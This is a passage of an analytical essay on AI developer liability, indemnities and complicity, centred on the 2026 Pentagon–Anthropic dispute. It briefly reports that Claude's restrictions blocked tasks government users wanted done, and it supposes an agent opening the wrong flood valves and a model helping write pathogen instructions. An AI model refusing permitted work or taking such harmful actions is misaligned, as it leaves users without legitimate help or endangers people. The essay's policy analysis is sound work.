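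Class actions raise the chance that a harm leads to a successful lawsuit, because one suit can cover everyone with a similar claim. Lawyers who would refuse a $20 case would take a $200 million one, and the advertiser would then have a good reason to pay for the $1 million limit on messages. The small-loss problem is therefore much less serious where a class action is available.

Class actions have already worked against AI companies. Few authors could have afforded to sue Anthropic on their own over pirated books, but together they won a $1.5 billion settlement. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognized faces in photos. The users didn't have to prove that they had lost money, because Illinois law sets damages of at least $1,000 for scanning someone's face without consent. A legislature can thus let people sue over surveillance even when they have lost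 no money.

Companies can block class actions by their own users. ABA Journal's *The End of Consumer Class Actions?* describes how Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on a discounted phone. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that AT&T could hold them to a contract that required private arbitration and barred group claims. AI developers can use the same clauses, although Bot Mutiny reports that a judge recently refused to enforce xAI's arbitration terms because the notice on its sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough. The clauses bind only people who accepted them, so the 10 million strangers could still sue together.

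Courts might not allow class actions over AI harms. In 1995 Posner refused to let hemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products sue as a class, partly because negligence law differs between states and partly because the size of the claim might force the makers to settle a weak case. The makers had won 12 of the 13 cases that had reached judgment, though Klerman's *Posner and Class Actions* reports the reply that they had probably settled the cases they expected to lose. A class action over an AI fault that affected people in all 50 states could face the same objection about state law.

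Klerman also describes a conflict of interest. People with $20 at stake don't supervise their lawyers, who may be tempted to accept a low settlement that pays them generous fees. A class action might therefore make the advertiser pay something, but much less than $200 million.

Weil, who is more optimistic about liability, helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable if its AI did something that would be a tort (a wrong that victims can sue over) if a human did it. The developer would not be liable if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. If an AI agent stole someone's identity, the victim would no longer have to name a precaution that the developer skipped, but would still have to find out that an AI was responsible, and which one.

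Public enforcers don't need a victim willing to sue, so California can take OpenAI to court over the break-in. They can also go after harms that nobody can price, as the robocall fine shows. But they need a law to enforce and enough staff to find violations. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that New York City can fine companies up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its rules on automated hiring tools, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. In October 2026, Connecticut barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, but this helps only applicants who bring a claim.

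## Can payment make up for an irreversible harm?

Suppose a victim does sue, wins and collects the full award. Compensatory damages are meant to put the victim where they would have been without the injury. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick made this standard exact by arguing that a payment fully compensates a person only if it leaves them no worse off than if the other party had never acted. If a chatbot's mistake costs a traveler $400, a payment of $400 plus something for the trouble meets that standard.

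No payment can compensate a resident who drowns because the utility's agent opened the wrong valves. The family may receive money and need it badly, but that makes up for some of the family's loss and none of the resident's. If a spill wipes out a fish that lived in only one river, the polluter can pay for the lost catch but can't replace the fish. Payment also can't take a dangerous design out of circulation. If a model helps someone write instructions for making a pathogen and thousands of people copy them, the developer could pay everyone hurt so far, but other people could still use the instructions.

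Irreversibility alone isn't the problem. Nobody can unburn a garden shed, but an insurer's check will buy another one just as good.

### How much money would be enough?

The economists Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, call a good irreplaceable if its owner can't buy an equivalent, or wouldn't choose to even if someone paid for the loss. Their examples include family snapshots, a pet, good health and the life of a spouse or child. They measure the value of such a good in two ways. The "ransom", R, is the most that a person would pay to avoid a certain loss. The "compensation", C, is the least they would accept to put up with it. If W is the person's wealth, U_b is how well off they are with the good and U_a is how well off they are without it, then

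U_a(W) = U_b(W − R)

U_a(W + C) = U_b(W)

If someone's shed is destroyed, the most they would have paid to prevent the loss and the least they would accept as compensation both equal the price of a new shed. For the loss of their life, the two amounts are far apart. They can't pay more than they own to prevent it, but there may be no payment they would accept in exchange for it.

Most safety decisions involve small changes in risk, and for these Cook and Graham use a value, V, that normally lies between the other two. If V is $10 million, a person would pay about $1,000 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000.

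The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which every doubling of wealth makes a person better off by the same amount. The person owns $1 million and can buy insurance at a fair price.

| After the loss, $1 million is worth only as much to them as | R | V | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 was before | $800,000 | $1.6 million | $4 million |
| $1,000 was before | $999,000 | $6.9 million | $999 million |

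The loss in the second row is close to death. Someone in that position would accept ordinary sums to take a small risk of it, but would need nearly a billion dollars to agree to the loss itself.

Cook and Graham also show that sensible people don't fully insure irreplaceable things. The person in the table would insure against lost earnings and medical bills but not against the rest of the loss, because an extra dollar would do them no more good afterwards than before. For the same reason, parents have no financial reason to insure a small child's life, however much they love the child. They conclude that courts shouldn't try to fully compensate victims of death or serious injury, because firms would spend too much on safety if they had to pay C rather than V, the amount people would pay for protection.

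A payer that owes V for each death has about the right incentive to prevent deaths, even though the money restores nobody, and this helps the case for transferring liability. So the earlier condition that money must be able to repair the harm is too strict if the only aim is to make the payer careful. But the payer has to owe something close to V, and in American wrongful-death cases the award usually depends on what the survivors lost, such as the dead person's earnings. The death of a retired person with no dependents can cost the payer far less than V.

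### Asking first or paying afterwards

Damages let someone cause a harm without the victim's agreement and then pay a price that a court sets. The law often doesn't allow this. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways of protecting what a person is entitled to:

| Rule | What others may do | Example with a house |
| --- | --- | --- |
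| Property rule | Take it only if the owner agrees to a price | A buyer needs the owner's consent |
| Liability rule | Take or destroy it, then pay what a court or agency decides | A government takes the house to build a park |
| Inalienability | Nothing, even if the owner agrees | A court won't enforce a sale the owner signed while drunk |

Accidents fall under liability rules because people can't negotiate beforehand with everyone they might injure. Drivers, for example, don't know whom they will hit. A thief could have asked the owner, so the law doesn't let him settle the matter by paying what the stolen goods were worth. A court's valuation is only an estimate, so the thief's willingness to pay it doesn't prove that he values the goods more than the owner did. Calabresi and Melamed think criminal penalties exist partly to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever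 they like.

The water utility is between the driver and the thief. It doesn't know whether there will be a flood, but it knows who lives below the valves and could ask their permission. Its indemnity treats the residents' lives as something the utility may put at risk and pay for later.

Giving every resident a veto wouldn't work either. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a town would pay up to $10 million to turn 1,000 plots into a park, and each owner values their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total. Everyone could gain, but the sale will fail if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. With thousands of residents, a city council or water regulator would have to decide for them.

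The law forbids some bargains between willing parties because they would harm outsiders too much. If a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, a tax equal to the neighbors' losses might be so high that no buyer would pay it. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a ban then avoids having to calculate the tax. They also defend bans where nobody can put an objective price on the harm, and they mention future generations facing damage they are "powerless to reverse." The pathogen instructions fit this description well, because the customer and the developer might both want the deal, but it would endanger most of the world and some people not yet born.

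Bans can also harm people. Calabresi and Melamed warn that a rule keeping a town's beaches clean may preserve a resort for the rich and put the townspeople out of work. A developer that refuses a use should likewise ask whom the refusal harms.

### Why not permit every risk and pay the victims?

Nozick was a libertarian and reluctant to forbid things, so he asked why a society should prohibit any act if the person who does it compensates the victims. He gave several answers.

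One objection is that even full compensation can be unfair. It leaves victims exactly as well off as before, so the person who harmed them keeps all the gain, whereas the buyer and seller in an ordinary sale share it. If the utility saves $15 million a year by using the agent and only compensates flooded residents for their losses, the residents get no share of the savings that their exposure to the risk made possible.

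No payment can make up for some injuries, so a rule that permits an act only if its victims receive full compensation already forbids acts that cause those injuries. Nozick also worried that people might cause harms they couldn't afford to pay for, and that letting people harm others as long as they pay treats the victims as means to someone else's ends.

Nozick's most original answer is that people would live in fear even if they knew they would be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbor broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbor was lucky. If a stranger then said, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," the same person would spend the month afraid. If the stranger threatened many people, those whose arms were never broken would be frightened too, and nobody would owe them anything. Nozick admitted that this explanation would be shallow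 if people could get used to such threats. It also depends on people knowing about the danger. Residents who have never heard of the agent won't be afraid of it, even though it is no safer for them.

Nozick didn't want to prohibit every risk that people hadn't agreed to, because that would stop many worthwhile activities. A society may allow mining and trains even though they endanger passersby as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. He saw three options for a risky act: forbid it, permit it if the people actually harmed get paid, or permit it if everyone exposed to the risk gets paid.

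An ordinary indemnity belongs to the second option. The third option suits death better because people can spend the money while they are alive. Suppose the valve disaster would kill 500 of the town's 50,000 residents. At 1 in 1,000 a year, each resident faces an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If V is $10 million, the fair payment is $100 a year per resident, or $5 million in total. The utility could afford to pay this as a discount on water bills, and having to announce the discount would probably start the public argument that an indemnity lets it avoid.

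Nozick was uneasy about forbidding people to take risks because they couldn't compensate anyone they harmed. Someone with epilepsy who loses the right to drive might never have hurt anyone, and he thought the people made safer might owe that person compensation. This argument has some force for an individual who depends on a car, but much less for a utility that managed its valves without an AI agent until last year.

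### Regulators and courts price lives

An obvious objection is that society routinely puts prices on deaths. A highway agency decides whether a barrier is worth building by comparing its cost with the number of deaths it would prevent, multiplied by a value like V, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The jury in the Key Largo case had to put a dollar figure on a death and a serious injury. If irreversibility were enough to rule out an activity, nobody could build a road or license a drug. A developer that refused every use with some chance of killing someone would refuse medical uses that save lives.

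The reply is right that irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to forbid a use. But regulators use these prices to decide how much safety to require before anyone dies. A highway agency that left out a worthwhile barrier couldn't defend itself by offering to pay the families. In the utility's case, a safeguard that prevented half of an expected 0.5 deaths a year would be worth $2.5 million a year at these prices, not counting the property it protects. That is a reason to install the safeguard, not to accept a promise to pay instead.

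The price also applies only to small risks. In the table above, V was $6.9 million and C was $999 million for the same person and the same loss. If a use exposed a few identifiable people to a high chance of death, multiplying a small-risk price by the number of expected deaths would greatly underestimate the compensation they would demand.

### The value of waiting

An AI developer that might cause permanent harm has a reason to delay that it wouldn't have if it could undo the harm. Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked this out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness.

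Suppose a use would bring $100 million in benefits, of which $10 million would come in the first year. There is a 50% chance that it would also cause permanent harm worth $160 million. A year of research would show whether the use is harmful. (The example ignores interest and the cost of the research.)

| Decision | If harmless | If harmful | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit now | $100 million | −$60 million | $20 million |
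| Wait a year, learn nothing, then permit | $90 million | −$70 million | $10 million |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, permit only if harmless | $90 million | Nothing | $45 million |

Waiting for the answer is worth $45 million, because the developer gives up $10 million of benefits to avoid an even chance of a large loss. Permitting the use now is worth $20 million on average. A developer that forgot it could learn something by waiting would compare only the first two rows and permit the use now.

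The $35 million difference between the last two rows is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a kind of tax on acting now. Subtracting the $35 million from the $20 million in the first row gives −$15 million, so acting now is worse than waiting.

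Waiting is not always right. If $70 million of the benefits came in the first year, as they might for a drug in an epidemic, waiting would be worth only $15 million and the developer should go ahead. It should also go ahead if the chance of harm were below one in seven. But the research needn't be perfect, since a test that caught only 30% of harmful uses and never flagged a harmless one would just about justify the year's delay. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way."

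An indemnity changes only who pays for the harm, not the $20 million or the $45 million. A developer that has to pay for the harm would want the research done first. Once the customer has promised to cover the loss, the developer has no financial reason to wait and will lose a year's fees if it does.

The customer might then insist on waiting if it received all the benefits and had to pay the full $160 million. But courts are likely to undervalue a permanent harm. If the customer expected to pay only $60 million, starting now would be worth $70 million to it on average, and waiting a year would be worth at most $60 million. Both parties to the indemnity would want to start immediately, even though starting now would be worth $25 million less to everyone combined than waiting for a year's research.

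Waiting is pointless if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get through research from information they can get only by doing the activity. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is. If the activity is the only way to get the information, that is a reason to do some of it.

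Suppose a trial on a tenth of the utility's network brought a tenth of the first-year benefits, risked a tenth of the harm and settled the question. If the utility stopped the trial on finding harm, the trial would be worth $38 million on average, nearly as much as the research. But a year without a flood would reveal almost nothing about a 1 in 1,000 risk, so the trial would have to test the agent's behavior in rehearsed emergencies. Some harms also don't shrink with the size of the trial, because a single customer could publish a dangerous design that anyone could then use.

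### Losses with no ceiling

The example assumed that somebody could quantify the harm and its probability. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this may be impossible for the worst catastrophes, and that the result of the calculation then depends on cases nobody has data about. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents this argument, known as the "dismal theorem", in three steps.

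1. People can't learn the probability of an extreme event from experience, because they have seen few or none. Allowing for that ignorance gives the estimated probabilities a "fat tail", meaning that they shrink more slowly than exponentially as the events get worse.
2. The poorer people become, the more each remaining dollar matters to them. In standard economic models its value rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero.
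3. Multiplying the two can give an infinite expected loss. Society should then pay almost any price to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

The first step has a large effect. Suppose a forecaster has ten past measurements that follow a bell curve around a known average. If the forecaster treats the spread of those ten as the true spread, an outcome four standard deviations above the average has about a 1 in 30,000 chance. Allowing for error in that estimate of the spread makes the outcome about 40 times as likely.

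Weitzman (2011) answered critics by describing a race in the tail between falling probabilities and rising damages. The table uses invented numbers to show one case where probabilities fall faster and one where damages rise faster. Each loss is ten times larger than the one above it.

| Loss | Chance, if each is 1/100 as likely as the last | Expected loss | Chance, if each is 1/5 as likely as the last | Expected loss |
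| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | $10 million | 0.2% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.0001% | $1 million | 0.04% | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.000001% | $100,000 | 0.008% | $800 million |

An analyst can safely ignore the worst cases on the left because they barely matter, but on the right they matter most, and the total depends on where the analyst stops counting.

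Weitzman estimated roughly a 5% chance that the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures extremely crude. Climate scientists have since narrowed the range. To keep the expected loss finite, Weitzman assumed a limit on what society would pay to avoid the end of civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life but for everyone at once. The expected loss then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows.

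In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probabilities but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He also doubted that even the disasters Weitzman described would reduce consumption to zero. The philosopher Corey Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities to count. Both thought that the worst outcomes were very unlikely and that nobody knew how unlikely. They disagreed about whether that ignorance was a reason to leave those outcomes out, as Nordhaus thought, or to include them, as Weitzman did.

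Nordhaus makes the stronger case about the theorem itself. Taken literally, it would justify spending almost any amount to prevent any conceivable catastrophe, so it can't help a developer choose between uses. Weitzman's warning still matters where nobody can say how large the loss might be. The valve disaster could do only limited damage, because the network holds a limited amount of water and serves one town. The harm from helping someone design a pathogen has no obvious limit, and a promise to pay for it would depend on courts, banks and a solvent customer that might not survive it.

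## If the customer accepts responsibility, is the developer released?

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on two uses of Claude. The Pentagon promised to obey the law but, unlike the water utility, didn't offer to pay for any harm. An official told ABC News that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user," according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology* (2026). If the customer answers for what it does with the product, a developer could reasonably think its own responsibility ends at the sale.

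### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

Judge Rita Lin recounted the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

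In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language. On February 24, Hegseth met with Anthropic and called its concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private companies to fill government orders.

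Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each use. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. On weapons, his main objection was that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

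A customer's promise to act lawfully doesn't answer either objection. If the problem with surveillance is that too much of it is legal, the customer can keep the promise and still do what Amodei feared. And a model can mistake a bus for a troop carrier even when its operator is following the law.

The Pentagon had reasons too. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but that Anthropic's limits could jeopardize critical operations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. Under Secretary Emil Michael later testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A defense official described a similar exchange about shooting down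 a nuclear missile. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defense. Whichever account is right, no commander wants to have to call a supplier for permission during an attack.

### Two courts, two answers

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems. The next day Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

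The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. The law she was applying concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

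On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done. Lin had looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

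On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

The courts disagree about how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses to permit a use, and they weren't asked whether a supplier shares responsibility for the results if it agrees.

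### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the agreement's main clauses, including language the two sides added on March 2.

| | Anthropic's terms for the military | OpenAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
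| General rule | Many uses, with listed exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| What the developer can check | Nothing after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters, and its cleared engineers take part |

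The weapons clause depends on a policy that the Pentagon writes. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the clause, read literally, would no longer forbid anything. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, but in the published text only one Pentagon directive has a date, and the phrase about human control has none.

OpenAI relies more on the fact that its model runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. Anthropic had the clearer prohibition, but running in the cloud gives OpenAI the advantage of some chance of noticing a violation. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did."

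Claw Times, citing The Guardian, reports that by May seven companies had agreed to "any lawful use" on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

### Obeying the law and paying for harm

There is no public sign that the Pentagon offered to indemnify Anthropic. Neither Lin's account of the negotiations nor Amodei's statements mention an offer. OpenAI's published terms contain no indemnity either, and the only remedy they name for a breach is ending the contract. The contracts themselves might contain more. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing the government, many of them heavily redacted.

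A customer's promise to act lawfully is different from a promise to indemnify the developer. Suppose an agency uses a model to build files on 100,000 people from location records it bought legally, and one of them loses a job because their file is wrong. The agency has kept its promise to act lawfully, and nobody owes that person anything. Even if the agency had also signed a full indemnity, it would probably pay nothing, since surveillance harms rarely reach court.

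A promise to act lawfully is also hard for anyone outside the contract to enforce. The person who lost the job can't sue over a breach of OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI might not want to end a large contract on that person's behalf. The legal site Lawfare argues that contracts are structurally inadequate for governing domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the appeals court that existing law doesn't protect Americans adequately either. If both are right, a developer can't rely on the law or the contract to protect people adequately.

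### When the law releases a contractor

American courts sometimes release a supplier because the government made the decision. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. The escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer and won $725,000 from a jury.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

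1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Scalia reasoned that the government can't be sued over its own design choices, and that suing its contractors over those choices would have much the same effect as suing the government, because the contractors would raise their prices to cover the awards. He included the third condition because a supplier could otherwise protect itself by keeping quiet about a danger.

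An AI developer would have trouble meeting the first condition. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government then has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, so the defense fails. A general-purpose model is closer to the stock helicopter, since nobody at the Pentagon specified how Claude should weigh an ambiguous instruction. A model built to detailed military requirements might qualify.

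Amodei's emails to Michael explained how Claude could fail, which is the sort of warning the third condition requires. A developer that objects in writing and then gives in could therefore be better protected than one that never raised the problem. The defense also leaves the victim worse off than an indemnity does, because it removes the claim against the contractor without providing anyone else to pay. Service members generally can't sue the government for injuries in the line of duty, so Boyle's father had nobody else to sue.

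The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military sprayed over Vietnam in the 1960s, had no written promise that the government would cover their liability. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for cancer and other illnesses sued the companies, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to repay their shares, about $19 million and $3 million, plus their legal costs. They argued that the government had implicitly agreed to protect them because they had followed the military's specifications under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use on Anthropic.

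The Supreme Court rejected this claim for reimbursement in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and an open-ended promise to cover a company's losses would do that, so the Court wouldn't infer one. The Defense Production Act protects companies from some liability for obeying orders, but the Court read that protection as a defense they could raise in a lawsuit, not a promise to repay them if they lost or settled. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies deserved a chance to prove that the government had made such a promise.

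An official's remark that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility would carry even less weight in court than the Agent Orange makers' argument. If someone sued Anthropic over a military use and won, Anthropic could hardly use the remark to make the Pentagon reimburse it.

A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets defense agencies make a binding promise to indemnify contractors for risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear." The indemnity covers losses that insurance doesn't, except those caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers. In 1998 the Army used the statute to protect the maker of its anthrax vaccine. The Pentagon could presumably have made Anthropic a similar offer, which would have dealt with the risk of lawsuits, but Amodei didn't give that risk as a reason for refusing.

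### Sharing in a wrong

Courts decide who owes money, but whether a developer is responsible for helping someone else do wrong is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as complicity.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from cases in which many people cause a harm together and nobody's part makes much difference. In the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, hundreds of aircraft started a firestorm that would have killed about as many people if any one crew had stayed at home. If responsibility depended only on the difference one plane made, nobody would be responsible for the deaths. Kutz thinks people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own contribution changed the result.

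Selling a general-purpose product usually isn't participation in this sense. A company that supplies Claude for drafting memos doesn't take part in every operation the memos describe. Permitting a particular use changes this somewhat, because a developer that has considered a request and agreed to it can't easily say that the use had nothing to do with its intentions.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a more graduated view of complicity. They judge it by how bad the main wrong is, how voluntary and well informed the contribution was, how much it contributed to the wrong, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who knowingly helps can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen.

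A customer's promise to pay for any harm does very little to reduce the developer's responsibility. It doesn't make the developer's contribution smaller or less informed, and if anything it shows that both sides foresaw the danger. Compensating victims can reduce the harm that remains, which matters when the harm is financial. Compulsion matters much more. If Hegseth had forced Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's contribution would no longer have been voluntary, and most people would blame it much less.

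Lepora and Goodin think complicity can sometimes be justified. One of their cases is the camps in Zaire where aid workers cared for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. The men who had carried out the killing controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of Doctors Without Borders left, and other sections stayed longer. On Lepora and Goodin's account, those who stayed were to some degree complicit but may still have been right to stay, because sick people needed them. A developer could likewise decide that a defensive military use is worth some share of the responsibility for whatever goes wrong.

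More generously, accepting responsibility can be seen as part of a division of labor in which each party handles what it knows best. A pharmacist relies on the doctor who examined the patient and isn't expected to repeat the diagnosis. But a pharmacist who sees a dose ten times too high has to call the doctor, and shouldn't dispense it merely because the doctor offers to take the blame. Similarly, Anthropic can reasonably leave judgments about military necessity to the Pentagon, which knows far more about the subject. But Anthropic knows more about when Claude fails, and the Pentagon's acceptance of responsibility doesn't excuse Anthropic from acting on that knowledge.

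### A fine for late parents

Paying for something can also change how people think about it. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in 1998 at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, and published the results as *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes arrived late, so a teacher had to stay behind with their children. From the fifth week of the 20-week study, six of the centers charged 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing.

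Within a few weeks, lateness roughly doubled at the six centers with the fine, while it hardly changed at the other four. After the six centers dropped the fine in week 17, their parents kept arriving late about as often as they had while it was in place.

The fine made lateness more expensive, so an ordinary economic model predicts less of it. Parents who began arriving late only after the fine must previously have had a reason to be on time that was worth more to them than 10 shekels, and the fine must have weakened it. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, but after the fine they saw lateness as buying extra child care. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a less psychological explanation, in which parents learned from the fine that nothing worse than a 10-shekel charge would happen to them.

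Either explanation could apply to a developer that accepts indemnities for dangerous uses. Its staff might start to treat a refusal as the start of a negotiation, and customers might learn that they can bargain over its limits. The results from the last four weeks of the experiment are the most worrying, because they suggest that such a developer couldn't restore the old attitude just by ending the practice.

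The analogy is loose, however, and ten day-care centers in one city are a small sample. A payer that could owe $20 billion has a much stronger reason to be careful than a parent who owes $3. Parents also paid every time, while the utility would pay only after a disaster. The experiment is evidence that a small payment can weaken a moral restraint, but it is weaker evidence that a large indemnity will.

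### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument concerns democratic accountability, not payment. Voters choose the president, Congress controls military spending and can change the law, and courts can review what officials do, but nobody elected Amodei. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

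Law professor Alan Rozenshtein gave the example of Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then telling it which missions the plane could fly (Fortune, 2026). The problem would be greater if eight AI companies each attached their own list of forbidden missions, because private contracts would then decide much of what the country's armed forces could do. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a company refused to let its model help defend an ally the company disapproved of.

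This argument shows that a company shouldn't control military policy, but not that it has to take part. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may pick contractors who share its vision, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he promised to supply Claude at nominal cost during the change to another provider. Lockheed Martin is also free to decline to build a plane. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Rozenshtein himself filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract.

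An elected government's claim to decide also depends on voters and courts being able to hold it to account. It is reasonable to assume they can on missile defense, which Congress funds every year after public debate. That assumption is weaker for secret surveillance of voters, especially if the surveillance discourages them from speaking out. So the democratic argument gives Anthropic a fairly good reason to defer to the Pentagon on which foreign targets matter, but a weaker reason to defer on surveillance of Americans.

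The two sides of the autonomous weapons dispute partly disagreed about how reliable the weapons were. An election can settle who may accept the risk of an unreliable weapon, but not how reliable the weapon is. A developer that defers to the government on accepting the risk still has to tell it the truth about the weapon's reliability.

### If a rival will supply it anyway

Refusing may achieve nothing if someone else permits the use. Google dropped out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, after its workers protested, but the Pentagon's reliance on drone surveillance has grown since. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) compares Anthropic's situation to Google's and quotes a researcher who warned that Anthropic risked losing influence over how the military adopts AI.

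The philosopher Bernard Williams described the same problem in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should take the job.

The table uses invented numbers for a developer's version of the choice. If the developer permits the use, the expected harm is 100. If it refuses, a rival may permit the use instead, and that rival may be less careful.

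| Chance that a rival supplies the use | Expected harm after refusing, if the rival is equally careful | Expected harm after refusing, if the rival is 30% more dangerous |
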